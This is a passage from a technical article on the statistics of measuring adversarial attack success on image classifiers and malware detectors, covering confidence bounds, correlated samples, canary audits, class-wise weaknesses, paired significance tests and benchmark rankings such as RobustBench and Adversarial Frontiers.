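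In an extreme case of tuning, a tester searches for a long time, finds a successful perturbation for 400 of 1,000 images, and writes a program that applies each stored perturbation to its own image and leaves all other images alone. The program succeeds on 40% of the sample but almost never on new images, so an interval around 40% would be badly wrong as an estimate of p. But the 400 images are vulnerable, and V is still at least 36.1%.

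Exact binomial probabilities give a tighter lower limit than Hoeffding's bound. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for 400 successes in 1,000 is about 37.4%. The argument for tuned attacks still applies, since this limit also rises with the number of successes. The improvement matters most at low rates. With 30 successes in 1,000, the Hoeffding limit is below zero, while the Clopper–Pearson limit is about 2.2%.

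High attack success rates are the most informative. Torp and colleagues found that almost every network they tested had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget. If an attack succeeds on all 1,024 test images, the true worst-case success rate is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence.

No upper limit on V follows from an attack. Even if it fails on a million inputs, V could be 100%. An upper limit requires proofs. If a verifier certifies a share C of the sample, then U is at most 1 − C, and the same reasoning gives

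V ≤ 1 − C + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − α.

In the previous section's example, the true rate on 1,000 images was between 39% and 48%. To extend this range to all inputs of the same kind, the tester can set α to 0.025 for each side, which widens the range by 4.3 percentage points at each end. V is then between 34.7% and 52.3% at 95% confidence.

The tester also has to choose n without looking at the results. Someone who attacks images one at a time and stops when the success rate looks impressive will tend to overestimate it.

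### Related inputs

All these formulas assume independent inputs. Malware samples often aren't independent because they come in families, groups of programs that share most of their code. If an attack gets one member of a family past a detector, it will probably get the others past too, so twenty members of one family provide much less information than twenty unrelated programs.

Suppose that a test set consists of groups of m inputs each, and that the correlation between the results of two inputs from the same group is r. The sample is then about as informative as

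n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent inputs. With 1,000 apps in 50 families of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 95. The margin at a success rate of 50% is ±10 points, three times the ±3.1 in the table. If every family stands or falls as a whole, the sample is worth only 50 inputs.

A tester who doesn't know r can calculate one success rate per family and treat the families as the sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of any independent numbers between 0 and 1, so the lower limit on V still holds with the number of families in place of n. With 50 equally large families and a measured rate of 40%, V is at least 22.7%. This assumes that the families are an independent sample of those the detector will be used on. Collecting more members of the same 50 families would not improve the limit.

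Repeated attacks on the same input are not independent. *ARMOR++* ran each attack with three random seeds but based its confidence intervals on the number of images. For 713 images and a success rate of 50%, the margin is ±3.7 percentage points. Treating all 2,139 attempts as independent would have reduced it to ±2.1, even though they cover the same 713 images. The paper reports the variation between seeds separately.

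*ARMOR++* combines the three seeds by majority vote, so an image counts as a success only if at least two attempts succeed. This summarizes a typical run reasonably well but estimates V poorly, because one success is enough to show that an image is vulnerable. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.3 on every image, the majority rule would give 22%, while counting every image with at least one success would give 66%.

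### Chosen classifiers and repeated training

The lower limit on V also assumes that nobody used the test inputs to choose the classifier. Suppose a developer trains 20 classifiers, attacks each on the same 1,000 images, and publishes the one with the lowest success rate. If the attack's true success rate is 50% for all of them and their results are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 47% on average, so the published classifier will look about 3 points more robust than it is. The effect is smaller in practice because the results are correlated when classifiers share test images.

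A researcher who wants to demonstrate a powerful attack has the opposite incentive and might report the classifier with the highest rate, about 53%. This selection can make the lower limit on V too high. If all m candidates were fixed before the tester drew the inputs, replacing α with α/m restores the guarantee. For 20 candidates and 1,000 inputs, the amount to subtract rises from 3.9 to 5.5 points. If the developer kept modifying the classifier in response to test results, no such simple correction exists, and the tester needs fresh inputs.

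Milder forms of reuse are easy to overlook. Torp and colleagues used validation images to choose which version of each network to keep, then took the 1,024 images they attacked from the same validation set. They chose the versions by ordinary accuracy or loss, not attack results, so the effect on the measured rates is probably small.

A confidence interval for one classifier also leaves out the variation between training runs. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so the same recipe produces a different classifier each time. Suppose five runs produce classifiers with measured success rates of 38%, 39%, 41%, 43% and 44%, each on 10,000 images. Each rate has a sampling margin of about ±1 point, but the rates differ by up to 6 points. Their average is 41%, with a margin of about ±3 points from the variation between runs. Estimating the recipe's average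 success rate therefore requires training several classifiers, because testing one classifier on more images doesn't measure this variation.

### More inputs or more search?

With a fixed amount of computing time, a tester can attack many inputs briefly or a few thoroughly. The lower limit on V is useful for comparing the two, because it falls if the search is too weak or the sample is too small.

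In the earlier example of attacks with random restarts, all images are vulnerable, so V is 100%. A single run succeeds with probability 0.9 on 40% of the images, with probability 0.05 on another 30%, and never on the rest. The tester can do at most 10,000 runs.

| Images | Runs per image | Expected measured rate | Amount subtracted | Lower limit on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 37.5% | 1.2 | 36.3% |
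| 1,000 | 10 | 52.0% | 3.9 | 48.2% |
| 200 | 50 | 67.7% | 8.7 | 59.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 69.8% | 12.2 | 57.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 70.0% | 38.7 | 31.3% |

The tester gets the best estimate with about 200 images. With 10,000, the sampling error is tiny, but the attack misses most of the vulnerable images that need several tries. With 10, the attack finds as many of the vulnerable images as it can, but the sample is too small to conclude much. The best split between number of images and search per image depends on how quickly the success rate rises with more search, which the tester can measure in a small pilot run on separate images.

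Stopping the runs on an image as soon as one succeeds avoids much of the computation. In this example, most of the images in the first group need only one run, which leaves more runs for the others. The saving is largest against weak classifiers, because against a robust one most of the computation is on images where the attack never succeeds.

Once extra runs stop helping, the tester gains more by using some of the computing time for a different attack.

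### Sample sizes in current practice

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tests an addition to existing robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it used a fixed random quarter of the test images (2,500 of 10,000) and reduced the attacks from 100 steps to 40. It also left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four parts. For ImageNet, it used five images from each of 1,000 categories. Wang argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps, and that more steps seldom change the result for the other images.

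The measured robust accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the RobustBench ranking, which Wang attributes to borderline images that stayed correctly classified under the shorter attack. But the choice of images could also explain a gap of this size. If a classifier's robust accuracy is 74% on the full test set, a random quarter of the set gives a result within about 1.5 points of that in 95% of cases. Wang tested every classifier on the same quarter, so an unusually easy selection could have raised all the results. Running the 100-step attack on the same 2,500 images would separate the two explanations.

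Torp and colleagues attacked 1,024 images, which gives a margin of about ±3 points at a robust accuracy of 50%. With a budget of only 0.00001 per color value, one network had a robust accuracy of 96.0%, slightly above its ordinary accuracy of 95.8%. An attack cannot make a classifier more accurate on the same images, but they measured ordinary accuracy on the test set and robust accuracy on validation images. The margin on the robust accuracy is ±1.2 points, so the difference is well within the sampling error.

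Samples are often smaller when each attack is expensive. Maloyan's October 2026 thesis studies attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. It used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task. Its strongest attack made up to 1,000 queries per prompt, or 50,000 for a set of 50. Maloyan cites the cost of commercial models as one reason for the small sample. A proposition in the thesis gives a margin of ±19 points for 50 prompts. Bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws samples of 50 from the observed results, gives ±12 to ±14 points for rates near 50%, in line with the standard error.

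Maloyan therefore uses the sets of 50 prompts only to look for large effects, and pools four tasks to get 200 prompts per model, which gives a margin of error of ±5.5 to ±6.9 percentage points. The thesis describes 100 to 500 examples as typical of current work on language-model safety. The pooled margin accounts for the uncertainty from using new prompts for the same four tasks, but not from using new tasks. For example, if the success rates on the four tasks were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the average would be 50%, and adding a fifth task with a rate of 10% would lower it to 42%.

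## Can a low success rate hide a few very vulnerable inputs?

A success rate measures how many inputs an attack can flip within the budget, but not how easily each one flips. Suppose two classifiers each have 100 vulnerable images among 10,000 at ε = 8/255, so V is 1% for both. In the first classifier, all 100 images need a change of the full 8 steps to flip. In the second, 90 need the full 8 steps and the other 10 need only one. Even adversarial severity, the average minimum perturbation of the vulnerable images, differs only slightly, at 8 steps for the first classifier and 7.3 for the second.

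V applies to an input drawn at random, but attackers can often choose their input. For example, someone who wants to get one malicious file past a detector can start with whichever file is easiest to disguise.

### Rare inputs and small samples

A tester may never come across the very vulnerable inputs. If 0.1% of inputs flip under a tiny change, a random sample of 1,000 contains one on average, but there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that it contains none.

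As the previous section explained, if an attack fails on all n inputs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n.

| Inputs | Chance of missing a group of 0.1% | Upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

The rule works for any budget, including very small ones. To show that an attack flips fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs at ε = 1/255, a tester needs to see it fail on about 3,000 inputs without a success. One success among n inputs raises the upper limit on the success rate to about 4.7/n. A stronger attack might still flip some of the inputs that this one did not.

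### Planting vulnerable examples

Random sampling rarely finds rare inputs, so some auditors make their own. The idea comes from research on privacy, where an attacker tries to work out which examples a model was trained on. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) compared attacks on random images with attacks on canaries, examples planted in the training data to imitate the most vulnerable ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacks identified canaries at 2 to over 50 times the rate for random images. One defense that seemed among the most private on average ranked second worst on its most vulnerable examples.

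Jung and Szyller adapted canaries to adversarial robustness. In their main experiments, on CIFAR-10, the audit works as follows:

1. Train a reference network on the original training set.
2. For each image that this network labels correctly, find the runner-up (the wrong label with the highest score) and compute the correct label's lead over it.
3. Estimate the smallest lead that an attacker could leave, by subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient. This treats the network as linear near the image.
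4. Take the 500 images with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set, and change their labels to the runner-up. The images themselves stay the same.
5. Train a new network on the altered training set.
6. Find the canaries to which the new network gives the false label. Attack these with 20 steps of projected gradient descent toward the correct label, and count how many return to it within the budget.

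The last step reverses the usual attack, because a success restores the correct label.

Jung and Szyller audited standard adversarial training and two variants of it, TRADES and MART, none of which provides guarantees. TRADES explicitly balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, and MART puts more weight on examples that the network gets wrong. The audit also covered two certified defenses, randomized smoothing and CROWN-IBP. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. CROWN-IBP trains a network so that a verifier can bound its outputs.

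| Defense | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Canaries given the false label | Share of these restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |
| Randomized smoothing | 65.19% | 8.25% | 46.80% | 26.92% |
| CROWN-IBP | 26.85% | 15.25% | 32.80% | 31.71% |

The second and third columns describe ordinary test images. The budget was 8/255 in ℓ∞ for every defense except randomized smoothing, which has an ℓ2 budget, so its row is not comparable with the others. Planting the canaries changed each defense's robust accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

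For every defense, the attack restored canaries far more often than it flipped ordinary images, and it needed smaller changes to do so. Under adversarial training, it had already restored 61.13% of the mislabeled canaries at 4/255. When Jung and Szyller repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the share restored at 8/255 stayed between 88% and 91% for adversarial training and between 61% and 66% for TRADES. They also strengthened the audit by moving each canary closer to the decision boundary and retraining. Two rounds raised the share for TRADES to 73.81%.

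A certified defense gives each image a radius within which the label provably cannot change (or, for randomized smoothing, is very unlikely to). Under randomized smoothing, the average radius was 0.449 for regular images and 0.061 for canaries. Under CROWN-IBP, the averages were 0.0459 and 0.0090, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. The attack never restored a canary inside its certified radius, which is consistent with the guarantee.

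### Do canaries resemble natural inputs?

Jung and Szyller argue that the audit exposes weaknesses that average robust accuracy hides. But the gap between 91.10% and 36.82% doesn't measure the vulnerable tail of natural inputs, because an ordinary attack pushes a network from a right answer to a wrong one, while the canary attack pushes it from a wrong answer, learned from a false label, back to the right one. If a network has learned what cats generally look like, that may make it easier to push a mislabeled cat back to "cat".

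Another of their experiments supports this reading. When the training set contained ten copies of each canary instead of one, the share of canaries that the network gave the false label rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, but the share of these that the attack restored fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. A network that has memorized the false labels more firmly therefore looks more robust in the audit.

Selecting vulnerable images also contributes less than one might expect. Under adversarial training, canaries made from randomly chosen images, also with runner-up labels, had a restoration rate of 85.07%, compared with 91.10% for the selected images. The network rejected most of the false labels, which left only 67 canaries from random images. The 85.07% therefore has a margin of about ±9 points, a range that includes 91.10%.

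Comparing defenses is also difficult, because the rates cover different sets of canaries. Adversarial training and TRADES differ by 27 points in the share restored, but the attack restored 307 of the 500 canaries under adversarial training and 315 under TRADES.

The best evidence about natural inputs comes from a control group. For each canary, Jung and Szyller picked an image of the same class with a similar estimated lead and left its label unchanged. The network mislabeled 23.8% of these images (119) as the runner-up, and the attack corrected 118 of them within the budget, with an average change of 2.82/255. Some natural images are therefore close to a decision boundary, and the selection rule picks out some of them. But the network mislabeled all 119 before the attack, so they already count as ordinary errors. A more direct test would attack the control images that the network labels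 correctly and compare them with random images.

Even then, the result would not show how common such images are, because the auditor chose them. The audit also tests a network trained on false labels, not the one a developer would deploy. Canaries are better suited to privacy, because differential privacy guarantees protection for every possible training set, including one with planted examples, while a robust accuracy of 50% guarantees nothing about any particular image.

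### Weak classes

A tester can look for vulnerable natural inputs by splitting the test set into groups, most simply by correct label. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) did this for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The table shows four of the training methods it compared, all on the same type of network.

| Training method | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
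|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 46.54% | 28.10% |
| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.90% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 48.18% | 20.70% |

The first two methods have almost the same average, but their worst classes differ by 11 points. Fair Robust Learning gives weak classes more weight and larger perturbations during training. Chance cannot explain a worst-class robust accuracy of 16.80%, because each class has 1,000 test images. If all ten classes had a true robust accuracy of 46%, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 44%.

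Ordinary errors account for part of the gap. Without an attack, the network with standard adversarial training labeled 84.03% of all images correctly, but only 63.90% in its weakest class. If the same class was weakest with and without the attack, the attack succeeded on 74% of the correctly labeled images in that class, compared with 45% overall.

An attack might also search better on some classes than on others. Bosman, Münz and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* by using a complete verifier on three MNIST networks, with 100 test images of each digit. They still found significant differences between digits in how much change an image could withstand.

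Testers should interpret results for small classes carefully. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) warns that a low success rate for a rare class, or for one that the model already handles badly, does not establish robustness. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 validation images each, so an attack that never succeeds on one class's images could still have a true success rate of about 6% for that class. If every class had a true robust accuracy of 50%, the lowest measured accuracy among the 1,000 would be about 27% by chance. A tester who finds a class that looks weak should therefore check it on new images.

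*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares classes without running attacks. An image's score is about 1.25 times the gap between the correct label's probability and the highest other probability, or 0 if the network misclassifies the image. "Cat" had the lowest average score in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "dog" had the lowest in the other 4. Because the networks were trained in different ways, Shah and colleagues suspect the cause is that cats and dogs look alike.

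The score is closer to a measure of confidence than to a certified lower bound on the minimum perturbation, which is how they describe it. Rescaling a network's outputs changes its probabilities but not its labels, so the minimum perturbations stay the same. Yet such a rescaling raised one network's average score from 0.086 to 0.235. Two ImageNet networks had a class with an average score of 0.000, which means that for nearly all of its unaltered images, they either give the wrong label or favor the right one by only a small margin.

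Shah and colleagues also report that networks with higher average scores have wider gaps between classes. This is true of absolute gaps, but relative gaps tend to be smaller in networks with higher averages. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest average scored 0.335 on its weakest class and 0.654 on its strongest, about 2 times as high. Another network, with an average of 0.126, scored 0.024 on its weakest class and 0.258 on its strongest, about 11 times as high.

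### Summaries that reveal the tail

Vulnerable inputs may also be scattered across all classes. The distribution of minimum perturbations still reveals them, as long as the sample includes some. Bosman, Berger and colleagues computed such distributions for 12 MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image, they searched 200 values of ε between 0.001 and 0.399 for the largest at which a verifier could prove that the label would not change. The search took almost two hours per image on average.

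The typical image revealed little about the most vulnerable one. The network with the highest median had a relatively low minimum, and 7% of the training images it labeled correctly could flip at ε = 0.012. Another network had no such images at that ε, but its median was lower. (With at most 100 images, the 3/n rule still allows a rate of about 3%.)

For larger networks, testers have to rely on minimum-norm attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run several of these attacks on each image and keep the smallest successful perturbation. No attack can find one smaller than the true minimum, so every percentile of the measured sizes is an upper limit on the true percentile for the same images. If the measured 1st percentile is 2 steps, at least 1% of the images flip at 2 steps or fewer.

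Estimating low percentiles requires large samples. In a sample of 1,000 images, the estimate of the 1st percentile depends on about ten of them. In a sample of 100, there is a 37% chance that every image lies above the true 1st percentile.

Averaging the lowest tenth of the values uses more of the data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) does this for networks that analyze tissue images. Its margin measures whether biology or some irrelevant factor dominates the network's representation of an image. This does not involve attacks, but the same statistics can be applied to them. Two networks had the same median margin, 0.20, but 12.9% of images had a margin of zero or less for one network and 22.5% for the other. The averages of the lowest tenth were −0.11 and −0.20, respectively.

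Another option is to average the reciprocal of each input's minimum perturbation, which *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) calls attackability. Suppose 99 images have a minimum perturbation of 1 and one has 0.01. That one image lowers the average minimum perturbation only from 1 to 0.99, but it raises the average attackability from 1 to 1.99. The paper also reports the median and the 95th percentile of attackability, so readers can see whether a few inputs dominate the average.

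A curve fitted to the whole distribution can miss a small group of very vulnerable inputs. Bosman and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the values follows a bell curve, was compatible with the results for 11 of their 12 networks. They suggest that this could spare testers from verifying many inputs. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, and with 100 images it normally rejects a fit only if that gap reaches about 14 percentage points. A network could easily pass even if 5% more images than the curve predicts flip under almost any change. Most of the networks that they trained on adversarial examples did not follow a log-normal distribution.

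## When can success rates show that one classifier is more robust than another?

An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the share of images that are vulnerable, so the classifier with the lower rate is not necessarily more robust. Suppose that the same attack succeeds on 20% of test images against classifier P and on 35% against classifier Q. If the attack finds a third of P's vulnerable images and seven eighths of Q's, the true rates are 60% for P and 40% for Q, and Q is more robust.

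In the earlier notation, the measured rate is (1 − m)V, where m is the share of vulnerable inputs that the attack misses. P's true rate is therefore lower than Q's only if

(1 − m_Q) / (1 − m_P) < 35% / 20% = 1.75.

The measured order is right unless the attack finds a share of Q's vulnerable images that is more than 1.75 times the share it finds of P's. In the example, the ratio is 2.6, so the measured order is wrong. With a wider gap between the measured rates, the order could be right even if the shares differed more, but the tester doesn't know either share.

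Uesato and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255. PixelDefend, a published defense, adjusts each image to look more like the training images before classifying it. Its robust accuracy was 75% against an attack crafted on the same network without this adjustment, while an adversarially trained network had 47% against a gradient-based attack. They then attacked both complete systems with a method that estimates gradients from pairs of random perturbations. PixelDefend's robust accuracy fell to 10%. The adversarially trained network kept 51%, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under the new attack but not under the gradient-based one. If each system is judged by its lower result, PixelDefend goes from 28 points ahead to 37 points behind.

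### Exact attacks and certificates

The order of the measured rates is the true order on the test inputs if the attack is optimal on both classifiers, as it was for the standard and hardened linear malware detectors described earlier. For most classifiers no such attack exists, but a verifier can sometimes settle the order instead. P is more robust than Q if

certified accuracy of P > measured robust accuracy of Q,

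because P's true robust accuracy is at least the left-hand side and Q's is at most the right-hand side. The tester needs a verifier only for P and an attack only for Q. A weak attack makes the condition harder to meet but can't make the conclusion wrong. For example, PixelDefend's robust accuracy is at most 10%, so certifying more than 10% of the same images for the adversarially trained network would prove that it is more robust.

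*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) provides data for such comparisons. Its method trains a "student" network both to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design and to be easy to verify.

| Images and ε (ℓ∞) | Teacher, measured | Student, measured | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
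| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

On MNIST, the student's certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's measured robust accuracy, so the student is robust on at least 15 more of these 10,000 images than the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the results don't show which is more robust. The teacher does better against the attacks, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for any teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each, so the teacher's true robust accuracy could be far below the measured one.

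The condition is easier to meet when both networks are easy to verify. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares several methods of training such networks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the true robust accuracy was between 63.61% and 65.56% for the network trained with SABR and between 61.27% and 62.62% for the one trained with TAPS. These ranges don't overlap, so the SABR network is more robust on these images. A third network, trained with MTL-IBP, had a range of 64.41% to 67.69%. This overlaps with the SABR network's range, so the results don't show which of those two is more robust.

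### Testing both classifiers on the same inputs

These results apply to the specific images tested. To draw conclusions about other images of the same kind, the tester also has to allow for sampling error, which is much smaller if the tester uses the same images for both classifiers.

Suppose that a tester attacks P and Q on the same 1,000 images, with these results:

| | Attack succeeds on Q | Attack fails on Q |
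|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on P | 380 | 20 |
| Attack fails on P | 50 | 550 |

The success rates are 40% for P and 43% for Q. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, ignores the 930 images with the same outcome for both classifiers. If the attack were equally likely to succeed on P and Q, each of the other 70 would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

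(|20 − 50| − 1)² / (20 + 50) = 12.0.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one of 12.0 or more about once in 2,000 tests. Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth distribution with whole-number counts. When there are few disagreements, testers use exact coin-toss probabilities instead. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), for instance, does so when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. If nine of ten disagreements favored P, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance alone would be 2.1%.

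Two separate samples of 1,000 images would not have been enough to show that one classifier is more robust. The standard error of the difference would have been 2.2 percentage points, and a gap of 3 points or more would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Testing both classifiers on the same images reduces the standard error to 0.83 points. To match that with separate samples, the tester would need about 7,000 images for each classifier.

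Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the saving for tests of language models, and the same formula applies here. If a_P and a_Q are 1 when the attack succeeds on an image and 0 when it fails, the variance of the difference between the two rates is

(Var(a_P) + Var(a_Q) − 2 Cov(a_P, a_Q)) / n.

The covariance term is zero for separate samples but usually positive for shared images, because images that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for another. In the example, the correlation is 0.86.

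In *CTBENCH*, six networks trained for verification on MNIST with ε = 0.3 tended strongly to fail on the same images. The verifier could not certify any of the six on 452 of the 10,000 images. If the failures had been independent, there would have been almost no such images. Based on the published counts, the verifier certified one network but not the other on about 1.6% of images for an average pair, compared with 11.6% if the failures had been independent.

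The same check applies to the student's lead of 15 MNIST images. The lead would be significant under McNemar's test only if the student and teacher disagreed on at most 51 images. If they disagreed as often as the *CTBENCH* networks, which would mean about 160 images, the lead could easily be due to the choice of images.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that a test's chance of detecting a difference depends on the number of inputs, the size of the difference and how often the classifiers agree. For an 80% chance at the usual 5% threshold, the tester needs roughly

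n ≈ 7.8 × (share of inputs with different outcomes) / (difference in success rates)².

If both classifiers are attacked on the same images, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point in success rate takes about 5,500 images when the outcomes differ on 7% of them, and about 1,300 when they differ on 1.6%. If each classifier is attacked on a separate sample and the success rates are near 40%, it takes about 38,000 images per classifier.

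Pairing removes much of the sampling noise, but it does not correct for an attack that is better suited to one classifier than the other. Suppose the original results for PixelDefend and the adversarially trained network, 75% and 47%, came from the same 1,000 images. McNemar's statistic would be at least 99 however the successes overlapped, so the tester would be almost certain of a ranking that better attacks reversed.

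*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for attacks on language models, where a program judges whether each attack succeeded. In one example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. This is because the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge therefore needs to have the same rate of each type of error on both systems, not just the same accuracy. In tests of classifiers, the tester can rule out false successes by checking each one, but the share of adversarial examples missed can still differ between classifiers.

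### Crossing robustness curves

Even exact success rates may not rank two classifiers the same way at every budget, because their robustness curves can cross. Göpfert (2019) therefore proposed comparing whole curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked at 22 recent conference papers and found that 12 reported results for only one budget. They also proved that for any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct two classifiers whose ranking on the first set is reversed on the second.

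The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that four of their networks misclassified under attack.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Maximum margin for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training comes first at the smallest budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest. All three budgets are within the range that researchers commonly use. (The rates come from projected gradient descent, so the true curves may cross elsewhere.)

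A fixed ε can also distort training. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks changed slope at about the ε used in training. This could mean that training had moved the decision boundary to just beyond that distance from many images, which would improve the score at that ε without improving much else.

### The case for a fixed public standard

RobustBench, the public ranking of image classifiers, uses one ε for each dataset and budget type. For CIFAR-10 it is 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers need such a standard because developers' own evaluations have often overestimated robustness. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted classifier themselves, so developers can't choose a convenient ε or a weak attack.

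RobustBench also excludes classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, classifiers that make random choices, and classifiers that solve an optimization problem for each input, as PixelDefend does. These exclusions make it more plausible that AutoAttack misses a similar share of adversarial examples for each ranked classifier, but they don't guarantee it.

If another attack reduces a classifier's robust accuracy below AutoAttack's figure, the ranking lists the lower figure too. A warning appears when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduces robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieve. Croce and colleagues added this check after a classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% kept only 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

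Classifiers in neighboring places in the ranking can still be hard to tell apart. In an early version of the ranking for CIFAR-10, the top two had robust accuracies of 66.56% and 65.87%, a gap of 0.69 points, or 69 images in 10,000. If they had been tested on separate samples of that size, the margin of error on this difference would be ±1.3 points. In a paired test, the gap is significant if the two classifiers' outcomes differed on fewer than about 1,200 images, but checking this requires both classifiers' results for each image.

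*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large because even simple programs detect almost all the images AutoAttack alters at that budget. However, AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, while falsely flagging 1% of ordinary images. When the attack was also designed to raise the likelihood the detector assigned to its images, the detector caught none.

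A more serious weakness is that developers can tune their defenses to a known attack and ε. Training against one attack sometimes improves the score against only that attack.

### Adversarial Frontiers

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed an alternative that compares classifiers over the whole robustness curve. It starts from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including σ-zero for ℓ0 and a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure. The attacks can start from several random points or aim at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries, counting every forward or backward pass.

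As in AttackBench, the smallest perturbations that any attack in the pool finds give a best-attack curve for each classifier, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. Running every attack in full is expensive, so they select a cheaper combination with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to any higher multiple of 100 queries, up to 1,000.
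3. Calculate how much closer each option would bring the combined curve to the frontier, per added query. The measure of closeness is the optimality score from AttackBench.
4. Choose the best option and repeat until the total budget is used up or no option helps.

For example, 100 queries that raise the score by 2 points are a better choice than 400 queries that raise it by 6. With 4,000 queries per image under ℓ∞, the algorithm gave 800 to the Fast Minimum-Norm attack and 3,200 to variants of the new Auto-PGD.

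The study covered 30 robust classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of them to allocate the queries and held out the other 13 for testing. The average optimality scores of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the allocation works on classifiers that weren't used to choose it.

They then compared the combinations with AutoAttack, which they ran at ten values of ε to approximate a curve. The table gives the results for the 13 held-out classifiers with 12,000 queries per image.

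| Budget type | Curve at least as close to the frontier | Robust accuracy at least as low at the usual ε | Average difference in robust accuracy at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest improvement under ℓ2 lowered an ImageNet classifier's measured robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the usual ε. It also used fewer queries there, at most about 7,000 per image for any held-out classifier, though those queries cover only one ε.

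### Ranking classifiers over the whole curve

The order of the classifiers depended heavily on ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked them with AutoAttack at each of the ten values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. Some of these moves may reflect tiny differences in robust accuracy, since most classifiers are near zero at large ε and a few images can change their order.

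Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing an ε by comparing each classifier with a hypothetical best defense, which is as robust on each image as the most robust classifier for that image. A classifier's score is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the best defense's curve. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations on two images are 4 and 2 steps for one classifier and 3 and 5 for another. The best defense then has 4 and 5. The area under each curve is the average of these sizes, which is 3 for the first classifier, 4 for the second and 4.5 for the best defense, so the classifiers score 67% and 89%.

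The table shows the CIFAR-10 classifier that came first for each budget type, and its place among the 20 for the others.

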